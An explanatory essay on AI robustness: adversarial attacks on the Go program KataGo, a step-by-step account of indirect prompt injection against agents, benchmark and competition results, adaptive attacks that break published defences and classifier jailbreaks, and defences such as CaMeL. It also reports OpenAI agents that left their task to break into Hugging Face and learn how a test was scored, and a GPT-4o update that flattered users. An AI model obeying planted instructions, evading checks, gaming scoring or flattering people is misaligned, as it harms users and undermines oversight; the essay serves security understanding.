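KataGo's network was convolutional, meaning that it combined information from small neighbouring patches of the board. The developer had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule might fail for a large ring. For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a new Go program using a transformer, a network that can relate distant points on the board directly. They estimate that at 32,768 visits it plays at the level of top human professionals.

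The original attacker, which had never trained against the new program, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits, again with a ring. So convolution cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play training, which all the vulnerable programs share.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result from mixing the two kinds of network. On 24 games from Wang and colleagues' work, the mixed network reduced the cyclic attack's chance of success from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. But these games came from the old attacker, and the pure transformer also did well against that attacker before losing to a retrained one.

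| Defence | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | 0% | 92% (same ring, slightly varied); 91% (gift attack, 512 visits); 56% (larger ring, 65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds | A few per cent at most | 81% (512 visits) and 4% (4,096 visits) for one attacker; 42% (65,536 visits) for another |
| Transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

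The search settings and the amount of attack training differ from row to row, so the table cannot be used to rank the defences. Within each row, though, the result against the old attacker was almost no help in predicting the result against a new one.

### What training on known attacks achieves

Someone might conclude from the right-hand column that the defences were useless, but two comparisons suggest otherwise.

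An attacker that had used less than 14 per cent as much computing as the undefended KataGo beat it in 72 per cent of games at 10 million visits. After nine rounds of defence, the last attacker won 42 per cent at 65,536 visits and had used 26 per cent as much computing as the defended program. Relative to its target, the attacker used about twice as much computing and won perhaps half as often. *Beyond the Board* reports the same general pattern, with new attacks on the defended programs needing more computing than attacks on the original.

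The benefit was smaller at low search settings. After the equivalent of 500 days on one graphics processor, the separate attacker was winning over 60 per cent of games at 256 visits. The original attacker had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended KataGo.

Once somebody has found an attack, defending against that exact attack takes little computing. During the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. The low percentages for the attackers are consistent with this because they compare an attacker's computing with all the computing used for the defended program, most of which probably went into making KataGo good at Go in the first place.

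Blocking known attacks helps a good deal when many people can copy an attack but few can invent one. Anyone could have learned the original cyclic attack from published games, but making a new one took a research team and a lot of computing. The refits of the Typhoon and the Fw 190 made sense for a similar reason, because gunners on the ground could not quickly get guns that could pierce the new plates.

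Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program completely. Training attackers would first have to take much less computing, because finding the attacks used most of the computing. They also suggest training against a varied group of opponents, and defences that update while an attacker is still learning.

### How far the results apply to general models

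KataGo remained vulnerable even though it should be easy to make a Go program robust. KataGo plays far better than any person, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the game doesn't force a choice between playing well and resisting tricks. Skill at ordinary tasks is therefore not enough to make a system robust. Tseng and colleagues expect more open-ended systems to be harder to protect.

The attackers also had advantages they might lack elsewhere. They could play as many games as they liked against a copy that never changed, and they could see how its network rated any position. People can do the same with a model they have downloaded, but a company that runs a chat model on its own computers can limit attempts, look for accounts that keep probing, and change the model when it finds an attack.

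The training was also different. KataGo learned from games against itself and the classifiers from labelled pictures, while general models learn from a huge variety of material, which might include more of the unusual cases. Kang and colleagues have a little evidence on this. A network trained on about a billion pictures, roughly a thousand times the usual number, scored 19.0 against their unforeseen attacks, while the same design with ordinary training scored 13.4. That is a small improvement for so much more data. The experiment is from 2019, and current models are much larger and learn in other ways.

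Developers of general models can use the same test procedure, checking a defence against the attacks it trained on and then letting a new attacker practise against the defended system before they decide how well it works. The percentages do not apply to general models, because every misnamed photograph or lost game counts as a failure in these tests, whatever its consequences, while a developer of a general model cares most about a few kinds of seriously harmful output.

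These experiments test the aircraft comparison better for new weapons than for new missions. The attacks changed, but the classifiers still labelled images and KataGo still played Go. This is closer to the case of the OV-10A, which faced heavier guns in the role it was built for, than to that of the P-47, which changed roles.

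## Chat models put to work as agents

A chat model changes roles, much as the P-47 did, when its developer turns it into an agent. An agent uses tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line to carry out tasks over many steps. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests from users, but an agent also reads web pages, emails and files that strangers wrote, and any of these could contain instructions.

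### What refusal training protects against

A language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant. In one common method, people or other models compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. When the request is harmful, the preferred answer is a refusal. After enough examples, the model also refuses many harmful requests that were not in its training.

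This protection assumes that the attacker is the user and that the harm is visible in the request. It is incomplete even against that threat, because some users find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

Refusal training carries over fairly well from chat to agents when the user is still the attacker. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Without the extra safeguards, the model refused 90.3 per cent of malicious requests when it worked as a coding agent, and 85.7 per cent when it operated a computer through the screen. In conversation, it responded harmlessly to 99.7 per cent of harmful requests about elections. These were different requests, so the gap does not measure the effect of the new role, but the training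 still worked for most of the agent requests.

### How a prompt injection works

In a prompt injection, the harmful instructions are in material that the model reads. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of the attack, which they called indirect prompt injection. Until then, they wrote, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. The attack has five steps:

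1. An attacker puts instructions where an agent is likely to read them, such as on a web page or in an email. The text may be invisible to a person.
2. A user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the day's emails.
3. The agent opens the attacker's email, and the text joins the developer's instructions and the user's request in the model's input.
4. The model has no reliable way to tell which parts of its input are orders and which are only material to work on. If the attack succeeds, it treats the attacker's text as part of its task.
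5. The agent carries out the instructions with the user's own access. It might forward private messages to the attacker, for example.

Refusal training is a poor defence here because forwarding a message is an ordinary task that is harmful only when the wrong person asks for it. A model that refuses every request for help with a weapon could still send its user's bank statements to a stranger.

Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and applications they had built themselves, but they gave examples instead of success rates. They also noticed that some systems filtered what the user typed but not what the model retrieved, a gap similar to that left by armour fitted only at the front and rear.

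Using a chat model as an agent gives attackers more ways to reach it and lets them do more damage. Anthropic says that every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script could carry malicious instructions to an agent with a browser. A chat model that obeys such an instruction can mislead its user, but an agent can also delete files or spend money.

### The first large test

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with four simulated settings: an office, a messaging service, a travel agency and a bank. The test has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. It pairs each task with every goal in the same setting, which gives 629 pairs, including 240 from the office's 40 tasks and 6 goals.

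In each trial, the agent came across the attacker's instructions while working on the user's task. A program then checked what had changed, such as whether money had left the account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge, because an injection that fooled the agent might fool the judge too.

The attacks succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases against the best agents, and adding a separate program to detect injections reduced the rate to 8 per cent. But the agents of 2024 solved fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks even when nobody attacked them. More capable agents tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak agents that obeyed the attacker often failed to finish the attacker's task, which made them look safer than they were.

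The attacks were also general-purpose, and Debenedetti and colleagues had not adapted them to each defence. They designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add stronger attacks.

### Direct and indirect attacks compared

A public competition in the spring of 2025 compared direct requests to an AI agent, which refusal training covers, with instructions planted in material the agent would read, which it does not. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran the competition with support from the British government's AI Security Institute and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules in 44 simulated jobs.

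More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4 per cent of the total. The attack success rates in the table are higher because they are per session, and a participant could presumably make several attempts in one session.

| Kind of violation | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking private information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
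| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Indirect attacks succeeded nearly five times as often as direct ones. The ratio was smallest for forbidden content, which refusal training mainly addresses, and largest for forbidden actions, which only an agent can take. We would expect this pattern if the models' protection had been designed for conversation.

The comparison was not controlled, because participants chose their own methods and some jobs may have suited indirect attacks better. But a ninefold difference for actions is hard to explain by these factors alone.

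As with the fighter, the overall risk depends on how often attackers use each route. The success rate over all sessions was 12.7 per cent, which implies that about two thirds of the sessions used direct attacks. If every participant had used only indirect attacks, and these had succeeded as often as before, the overall rate would have more than doubled to 27.1 per cent without any change in the models.

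Every model in the competition broke its rules at least once in every kind of job. Gray Swan then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models, including some from outside the competition. One attempt caused a violation in 20 to 60 per cent of the jobs, depending on the model, and for most models ten attempts caused one in nearly all of them. Better general ability did little to improve resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but was not proportionally more resistant.

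The difference between direct and indirect prompt injection has persisted. In August 2026, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injections but failed more often when the attack came through tools and outside content.

Resistance also differs greatly between developers' models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a later competition in which 464 participants tried only indirect attacks on 13 models. About 3.2 per cent of 272,000 attempts succeeded. The rate was 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a developer's countermeasures seem to matter a good deal.

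### Attackers who study the defence

The Go programs resisted old attackers and then lost to newly trained ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern with language models. Attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 published defences tested, although the success rates previously reported for most of them were near zero.

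Each adaptive attacker tried an attack, changed it based on the result and tried again. In some versions another language model proposed the changes, and in others people did. The table gives the best result of the automated attacks on five of the defences against prompt injection.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart | over 95% |
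| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections | 96% |
| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again with a neutral request and looks for the same actions | 95% |

The first two defences had let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's original attacks, and MetaSecAlign 2 per cent. The tasks stayed the same and only the attacker changed, so the low figures had mostly measured how weak the old attacks were.

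Defences against jailbreaks did no better. Circuit Breakers, a form of training meant to stop harmful answers, failed on every request in the test. Refusal training is therefore weak against direct attacks by a determined user as well as indirect attacks through planted instructions, though to different degrees.

People were still the best attackers. An automated attack succeeded in 69 per cent of a selection of cases, while the more than 500 entrants in a competition together succeeded in all of the same cases.

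Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, and put no tight limit on computing power. They also let the automated attacker see how suspicious each filter rated its attempts, which a real filter would normally hide. The results do not show that ordinary criminals could do the same, and Nasr and colleagues agree that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

Attackers also benefit from repeated attempts. In a test from Anthropic's system card of February 2026, reported by VentureBeat, a single attempt on an agent operating a computer succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. Within 200 attempts, 78.6 per cent of the attacks had succeeded, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. If every attempt had the same independent 17.8 per cent chance, ten would have reached 86 per cent, so some cases must have been easy to break and others very hard. The average rate is therefore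 a poor guide to any one case.

### What the tests of 2026 found

By September 2026 the best models resisted known injections well. Gray Swan had collected from its competitions 1,804 attacks that worked on a range of models. Against Claude Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 9.2 per cent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24 and 53 per cent of the time against most of the others.

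Even at a success rate of 0.1 per cent, an attacker who writes 1,000 different emails can expect about one to work, and can then send that one to everybody.

Figures like these also go out of date. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0 per cent after 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, citing that model's own system card. In the September card, the same model's rate was 4.8 per cent. Between the two cards, Anthropic stopped reporting results for some older models, which allowed it to add 670 attacks and nine scenarios. Other changes to the test may explain part of the rise.

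Anthropic also reported results against adaptive attackers that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios. Each attacker made 200 attempts per scenario. The second attacker had trained for longer than the first and on more varied attacks. The last column shows results with added "probes", which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
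|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker and much less safe against the stronger one. The probes helped every model, but even with them, the stronger attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

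Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who trained on the same scenarios used in the test. A real attacker usually does not know exactly what the agent is doing, and 200 attempts might attract attention. However, Gray Swan trained its attackers against earlier Claude models, which made the test easier for Fable 5.1. The Go results suggest that an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 itself would do better.

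Attacks succeeded much less often in other kinds of work. When Fable 5.1 operated a computer through the screen, only 2 of 2,800 attempts succeeded. In a test of browser agents, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded without safeguards and none did with Anthropic's full set. No successes in 110 scenarios is a good result, but the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as 2.7 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The testers had also developed these attacks against an older model.

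### A safeguard that exposed an older model

Fable 5.1's failures in the coding test all came from requests passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Because Fable 5.1 is good at hacking, Anthropic added a filter that looks for signs of misuse and hands suspicious requests to the older model. In the stronger attacker's test, the filter handed over about 64 per cent of requests. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. If requests and attempts match roughly one to one, attacks that reached Opus 4.8 worked nearly nine times in ten.

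So a safeguard against users who want to hack other people left honest users more exposed to prompt injection. The Il-2 had a similar problem, because the weight of its armour against ground fire was one reason for removing the gunner who would have protected it from fighters.

This weakness appeared only when the attacker had adapted to the scenarios. The known attacks in Gray Swan's collection succeeded at almost the same rate against the older models (1 in 1,653) as against Fable 5.1 (4 in 5,471).

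The results don't show that Fable 5.1 would be nearly immune without the filter. The model answered only the requests that the filter let through, and the blocked requests may have contained different kinds of attack. To find out, testers would have to run the same attacks with the filter off. Fable 5.1 already has a successor, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

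### Limiting what untrusted text can cause

Training, filters and probes are all meant to stop a model from obeying injected instructions. They resemble armour plate, and developers have added a lot of it since 2023. Anthropic now uses two layers in some products, with probes checking the text coming in and a filter checking the actions going out. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. But both layers are trained programs, and an attack that gets past one may also get past the other. Nasr and colleagues got past several filters used in combination.

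OpenAI has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Some designers therefore assume that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction, and limit what can happen next. The US Army took a similar approach in Vietnam, where its helicopters had duplicate hydraulic systems and foam around the fuel to let them survive hits that their armour had not stopped.

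CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, divides the work between two models. One receives the user's request but none of the untrusted text, and writes a plan as a short computer program. The other extracts facts, such as a date or an address, from the untrusted text, but it has no tools. Ordinary software then runs the plan, labelling each piece of data with its origin and checking every action against a set of rules before allowing it. An injected instruction can corrupt a fact, but it can't add a step to the plan.

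*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts CaMeL's rules with restrictions on which tools an agent may use. Under such restrictions, an agent allowed to send email can still email secrets to a stranger. CaMeL's rules can allow email in general but forbid sending private data to an address that came from an untrusted page.

The drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. One AgentDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file, so the agent has to take the account number from that file. A strict rule would block the payment or make the user approve it, while a loose rule would allow it even if an attacker had altered the bill to receive the money. The same problem arises in a task that requires the agent to find someone's email address on her website and invite her to a workspace.

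Some useful work also involves following other people's instructions, such as the steps for installing a program. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on filters for agents, uses AgentDojo alongside a newer test called AgentDyn, whose tasks include helpful instructions from third parties. An agent that ignored all third-party instructions would be safer but would fail some of these tasks. An agent that has to work out its next step from what it reads cannot plan from the user's request alone.

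CaMeL does not check whether the text is true, so a false hotel price on a web page could still mislead a user. People also have to write the rules, and they can overlook a harmful action just as an aircraft designer can overlook a direction of fire. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that plans written in a form of the programming language Python are hard to analyse well enough to guarantee where data will go.

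The two approaches can work together. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's FIDES, which also controls the flow of information, as one of a set of defences that also includes filters. Strict rules might barely limit the usefulness of an agent that only sorts invoices. A general assistant needs more freedom, so it has to rely more on the model's own resistance to attacks.

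### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test went outside their task and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board without permission and about 700 of them had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked. The danger came from the agents' own conduct, not from instructions planted by an outsider.

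## Anthropic's classifiers against chemical and biological weapons help

The P-47's armour had gaps because few people expected the plane to attack ground targets. Anthropic deliberately left gaps in one of its AI defences, the Constitutional Classifiers. These filters screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and leave almost every other kind of misuse to the model's refusal training and other safeguards.

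### From written rules to a filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described the first version in January 2025. The developers build it in four steps:

1. They write a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the filter should block and what it should allow. In one version, the blocked list included acquiring restricted chemicals, and the allowed list included high-school chemistry and common medicines.
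2. A language model without refusal training writes many requests and answers for each item on the lists.
3. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, and a language model adds new jailbreak attempts based on known ones.
4. The developers train two classifiers on the results. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the main model's answer.

Both classifiers are language models. The second one runs while the answer is appearing on the user's screen. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate is too high. Some harmful text can reach the user before the classifier acts, which happened in 1.17 per cent of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts in a test.

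Developers can cover a new threat by changing the lists and generating new examples, which is far easier than adding armour to an aircraft, but someone has to think of the threat first.

### Two systems in one paper

Sharma and colleagues were mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a subject. A person without training would need many correct answers to make a weapon, so a method that gets only one is much less of a concern.

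Anthropic tested a prototype with human attackers. It invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They had ten weapons-related questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

None of their 113 reports included answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's to count as a success. When answers had to match the unprotected model's detail, the best participant got answers to six questions across all their reports. One report at first seemed to show a complete bypass of the system, but the cause was a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

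Sharma and colleagues also ran a sample of the participants' prompts against different combinations of safeguards.

| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and input classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low probably because participants reworded their questions to get past the filters, and often changed what they asked. Even so, the classifiers worked far better than refusal training.

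The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which would make it useless as a product. The high refusal rate makes the red-teaming result less impressive, because a filter that blocks nearly half of ordinary traffic will stop many attacks even if it can't distinguish them from harmless requests.

The second system was much more practical. It used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed subjects and rules about chemical weapons only. It raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. In an automated test with kinds of jailbreak that the developers had left out of its training, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent.

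So the system that withstood thousands of hours of human attack was different from the one with minor drawbacks. The Go programs and the defences against prompt injection also did well against fixed attacks, but then failed against attackers who could adapt.

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of its classifiers that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. By the company's count, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. Most participants failed, so the filter was still a serious obstacle, but a single universal jailbreak could let many others through if its inventor shared it.

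### A cheaper successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described further attacks on the 2025 design and a replacement for it. The new "exchange classifier" checks the question and answer together, whereas the old output classifier checked only the answer. This makes a disguised answer easier to recognise.

The attackers again came from a reward programme, which this time used eight questions. The table shows the number of serious weaknesses, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

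| System | Serious weaknesses | Attackers' queries | Weaknesses per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 9 |

The exchange classifier's rate was less than half the old system's, but two weaknesses are very few to judge by. If the two systems were equally strong, chance alone would still produce a difference this large in the new one's favour about one time in four. The two-stage version had a similar rate, which makes a real improvement more likely.

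The exchange classifier cost about 50 per cent more to run than the old pair, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for savings. In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a larger one. The small classifier can be oversensitive because a false alarm only leads to a second check. Together with more efficient software and newer models, the two-stage design reduced the cost by a factor of 5.4.

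The final version starts with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces as it writes, so the probe needs almost no extra computation. This version uses about one fortieth as much computation as the exchange classifier. If the old pair added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run a model, the final version would add about 1 per cent, although the comparison is rough because the classifiers guarded different models.

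The final version flagged 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic in a trial where it was set not to block anything. That is 500 in a million, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single attack that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

The same had been true of the two-stage version within the reward programme. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A clean result from a reward programme therefore gives some indication of the skill an attack requires, but it does not rule out an attack.

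Getting past a filter can also make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with difficult science questions, on which Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2 per cent. Its score fell to 49 per cent under one kind of attack that had worked against the old classifiers, and to 32.3 per cent under another. Flak had a similar effect on Typhoon pilots, who stayed further away from well-defended targets and missed more often. But the gap between the scores under the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's abilities less.

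### The case for concentrating on the worst harms

The risk formula for aircraft treats every loss as equal. AI misuse ranges from a fake review to a weapon that kills thousands, so the formula needs another factor:

expected harm = sum over all kinds of misuse of (number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm from a success)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt fraud a million times as often as they attempt to make a weapon, but that a successful weapon does a hundred million times as much harm as a successful fraud. If the attempts are equally likely to succeed, a filter against weapons prevents a hundred times as much harm as an equally good filter against fraud. The weak point in this argument is the numbers, because estimates of rare catastrophes rely mostly on judgement, whereas air forces could count their losses.

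An imperfect filter may also work better against a long project than a short one. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process of 50 steps, all of which have to succeed. With an unprotected model's help, each step has a 95 per cent chance. With the classifiers, they assume that an attacker gets full detail on 60 per cent of the steps, like their best participant, and half the detail on the rest, where the chance of success is 50 per cent. The average chance per step is then

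0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77, or 77 per cent.

A filter that lowers the chance of completing each step of a harmful task from 95 to 77 per cent makes little difference if the task has only one step. If the task has 50 steps, the filter lowers the chance of finishing it from about 1 in 13 to about 2 in a million.

A reduction that large depends on the attacker having only one try at each step. If the attacker notices every failure and can try each step three times, with the same odds each time, the chance of finishing is 99 per cent without the classifiers and 54 per cent with them. Real projects probably fall between these two cases, because some failures are hard to notice and a second answer may repeat the mistakes of the first. Sharma and colleagues present their model only as an illustration, and acknowledge that people can recover from some errors by asking again.

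False alarms are another reason to keep the rules narrow. Suppose a million conversations include ten real attempts to get help with a weapon, and the filter catches nine of them. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent, it also blocks about 500 innocent conversations, or more than 55 for each attempt it catches. Many people would accept that many false alarms to prevent a mass killing, but not to prevent a few fake identity cards.

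Wider rules tend to produce more false alarms. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons rules, it refused about 1.74 per cent of ordinary traffic, compared with the 0.38 points that the chemical rules added. Twenty separate filters at 0.38 per cent each would refuse 7.6 per cent of conversations if their mistakes never overlapped, but only 1 per cent at the 2026 rate of 0.05 per cent each. The case for protecting against just a few harms was therefore stronger in 2025 than it is now, at least for the average user.

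The chemical-weapons classifier made more mistakes on chemistry questions than on general traffic, so it hindered chemists and students more than other users, which averages don't show. Hacking requests are even harder to classify, because people who protect computer networks ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Claude Fable 5.1's hacking filter also left honest users more exposed to prompt injection.

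### Subjects outside the rules

The allowed list for the chemical-weapons classifier includes ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), phishing scams and bombs. Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to treat requests about these plainly harmful subjects as "harmless" because they wanted it to recognise one kind of danger precisely, and a clear list of what to let through reduces false alarms.

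Anthropic also does not want its models to help with ransomware, but the only defences there are refusal training and any other filters the company has added. Refusal training alone stopped 14 per cent of the jailbreak attempts in the automated test. A low attack success rate on weapons questions is therefore not evidence that the models resist jailbreaks aimed at fraud or hacking.

The 2025 tests also used a chatbot and a fixed set of questions, and Sharma and colleagues leave open how well the classifiers would work in other settings. There is no reason to expect a weapons filter to stop most prompt injections, or a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

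### Attackers who use other models

A company's filter protects only the models it runs. Anyone can download an open model, run it on their own computer without a separate filter, and retrain it to refuse less. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (July 2026) reported that open models were approaching the hacking ability of the leading American companies' models. Criminals could also buy jailbroken models on underground markets.

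In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other programs use a company's model, and the resellers sell that access without permission.

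An attacker who uses an open model avoids the company's filters. Resold access still goes through the company's computers, so its filters should still work, but the company no longer knows who the customer is. If it closes the account, the attacker can buy access through another account.

Suppose 100 people want harmful help and a company's filter stops 95 of them. If 40 of the 100 use an open model instead, and that model is good enough to help half of them, the number who get help rises from 5 to 23, even though the filter works as well as before. This resembles the fighter whose armour stayed the same while the direction of fire changed. The filter still prevents most of the harm in this example, and it prevents more when open models are further behind the company's.

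The NCSC's findings are weaker evidence about weapons. The cyberattacks they concern exploited familiar weaknesses in computer systems and gave the typical attacker no new capability. The agency also did not find that filters had driven attackers away from protected models, and low prices might have attracted them to open models anyway. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need laboratory skills and materials as well as a model, so an open model might remove less of the difficulty than it does for a cyberattack.

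### The release pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He said the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

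If a new model can give more dangerous help, each answer that gets past the filter does more harm, so a failure rate that was acceptable for the old model may be too high for the new one. The classifiers therefore need not have got worse since Cunningham and colleagues described theirs as ready for production in January. Amodei did not name a subject in his explanation, so the weakness could equally be in the filters against hacking.

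Anthropic separately delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. It is partly meant to better secure the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers. The models Anthropic already sells remain available, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

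A pause by one company does nothing about its competitors' models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes other developers will copy Anthropic's practices, partly to attract staff and customers. He also proposes legislation, which Ortutay reports would block the training or deployment of models above certain levels of ability unless safety and security improve to match. Such a law could require filters on future commercial models, but it could not recall open models people have already downloaded.

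## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a failure with no test assigned to it

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people. It praised bad ideas, encouraged anger and urged users to act on impulse. Anthropic's classifiers and the filters against prompt injection are designed for cases where somebody is trying to cause harm. In this case nobody was trying to cause harm, because the fault came from ordinary training and affected people who wanted ordinary advice.

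Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models answer questions, treats it as pleasing users at the cost of accuracy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition that includes approval of the user's actions and self-image. Suppose a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the model replies that she did what was right for her. The reply disagrees with her, but it is sycophantic under the wider definition because it approves of what she did.

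### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and fuller of its two accounts. The company expected the change to be subtle, so it made no special announcement.

Users noticed the sycophancy anyway. One complained on OpenAI's forum, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, that the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes divine. Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. The programmer Simon Willison called it a big story and wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about it (Willison, 2025).

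By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for three or four days. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the update, published on 29 April.

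That account said the company had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Critics wanted more detail, and *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* called the explanation "paper thin". The second account followed on 2 May.

### How several small changes could produce flattery

Training a language model to be an assistant relies on scoring its answers, and each source of scores is called a reward signal. One signal might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users like it. The developer decides how much each signal counts.

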